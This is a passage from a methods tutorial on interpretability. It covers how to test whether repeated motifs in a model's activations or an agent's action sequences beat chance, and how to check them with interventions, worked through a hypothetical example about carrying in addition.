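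For action labels, a researcher can also calculate how often a pattern should occur by chance. *MASA* (2018), a method for finding motifs in noisy series, multiplies the frequencies of the pattern's labels and adjusts for shorter motifs it has already accepted. Suppose 40% of an agent's steps are searches, 30% are edits and 30% are tests. If the steps are independent, "search, edit, test" should occur 36 times in 1,000 positions, so 105 occurrences would be nearly three times the expected number. But if the framework forces a test after most edits, "edit, test" might begin at 25% of positions. The expected number for the longer pattern is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 100, so 105 occurrences would not be unusual.

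A null is also of little use if the search cannot find real motifs. Researchers usually check this by planting known patterns in a random walk, but Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues argue that this is too easy, since the search only has to distinguish random data from non-random data. They build their test series entirely from real recordings. They count a discovered motif as correct if its overlap with a known motif is more than half of the span the two cover together. With eight-value windows, a discovered motif can be off by two steps (6/10) but not three (5/11). For activations, a researcher could insert recorded stretches into other real recordings and measure how many the search recovers, or try the search on a looped model.

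### Changing the motif

A match that beats a null is unlikely to come from the features that the null preserves, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses the matching states. A researcher can remove a proposed motif by replacing its states with average ones, or transplant it by copying its states elsewhere.

The test is most informative when the researcher predicts in advance the effect at the motif's other occurrences. If two windows contain the same computation, a change that alters the result of one should alter the result of the other in the same way. Almost any large disturbance damages a model's output, so a fall in accuracy is not specific enough. The researcher should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, made at the same layer and positions.

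The grafted "cheese" states carried content, but a transplant can support a claim about an operation only if it moves the operation and leaves the content unchanged. Along the layer axis, the researcher can copy the weights of one matching stretch of layers over the other. As a control, the researcher can copy weights between layers that are equally far apart but did not match.

### One case, from match to verdict

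In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model reads a 10,000-token text that has sums scattered through ordinary prose. A search at layer 15 with m = 8 finds that the closest match is between "Add 36 and 59. The sum is" and "Add 28 and 47. The sum is", where each word, number and full stop counts as one token. Both sums require carrying a ten, so the researcher proposes that the motif marks carrying.

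The two windows lie 5,000 tokens apart, which rules out a trivial match. They also match each other more closely than the best pair in any of 99 surrogates that preserve smoothness and drift, so p is 0.01. But the surrogates contain no repeated sentences, and these two windows share six of their eight tokens, so the test does not rule out repeated text as the cause of the match.

Word order provides a quick check for artefacts. The model processes "Add 36 and" before the second number, so its activations at these three tokens cannot depend on whether the sum will carry. Any similarity there must come from the wording or the context, so the researcher compares only the last five tokens.

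The next test uses 200 new sets of three sums. In each set, two sums carry but have different numbers, like the original pair, and the third shares a number with one of them but does not carry, like 36 + 51. The two carrying sums are the closer pair in 150 sets. In an untrained network, they are closer in only 20, because the shared number has more effect than carrying. Carrying sums also tend to end in larger digits, so the researcher adds sums such as 30 + 59, which ends in a nine but does not carry. The result stays the same, so layer 15 seems to contain information about carrying.

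For the intervention, the researcher subtracts the states for 28 + 41, which does not carry, from those for 28 + 47, which does. Adding this difference to the states for 36 + 51 should change the answer from 87 to 97 if it transfers the carry. If it transfers the digit change from 1 to 7 instead, the model should calculate 36 + 57 and answer 93. Subtracting the difference from the states for a sum that carries should remove a ten, so 36 + 59 should give 85 instead of 95. The researcher will accept the claim if most other sums change by ten as predicted and few do after a random change of the same size to the states.

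After the transplant at layer 15, the answer changes by ten in only 6 of 200 sums, compared with 5 after random changes. In 90 others, the answer changes as if the digit had moved. Neighbouring layers give similar results. The researcher rejects the claim that the motif performs the carry. The layer 15 states differ between sums that carry and sums that don't, but the transplant mostly moved a digit.
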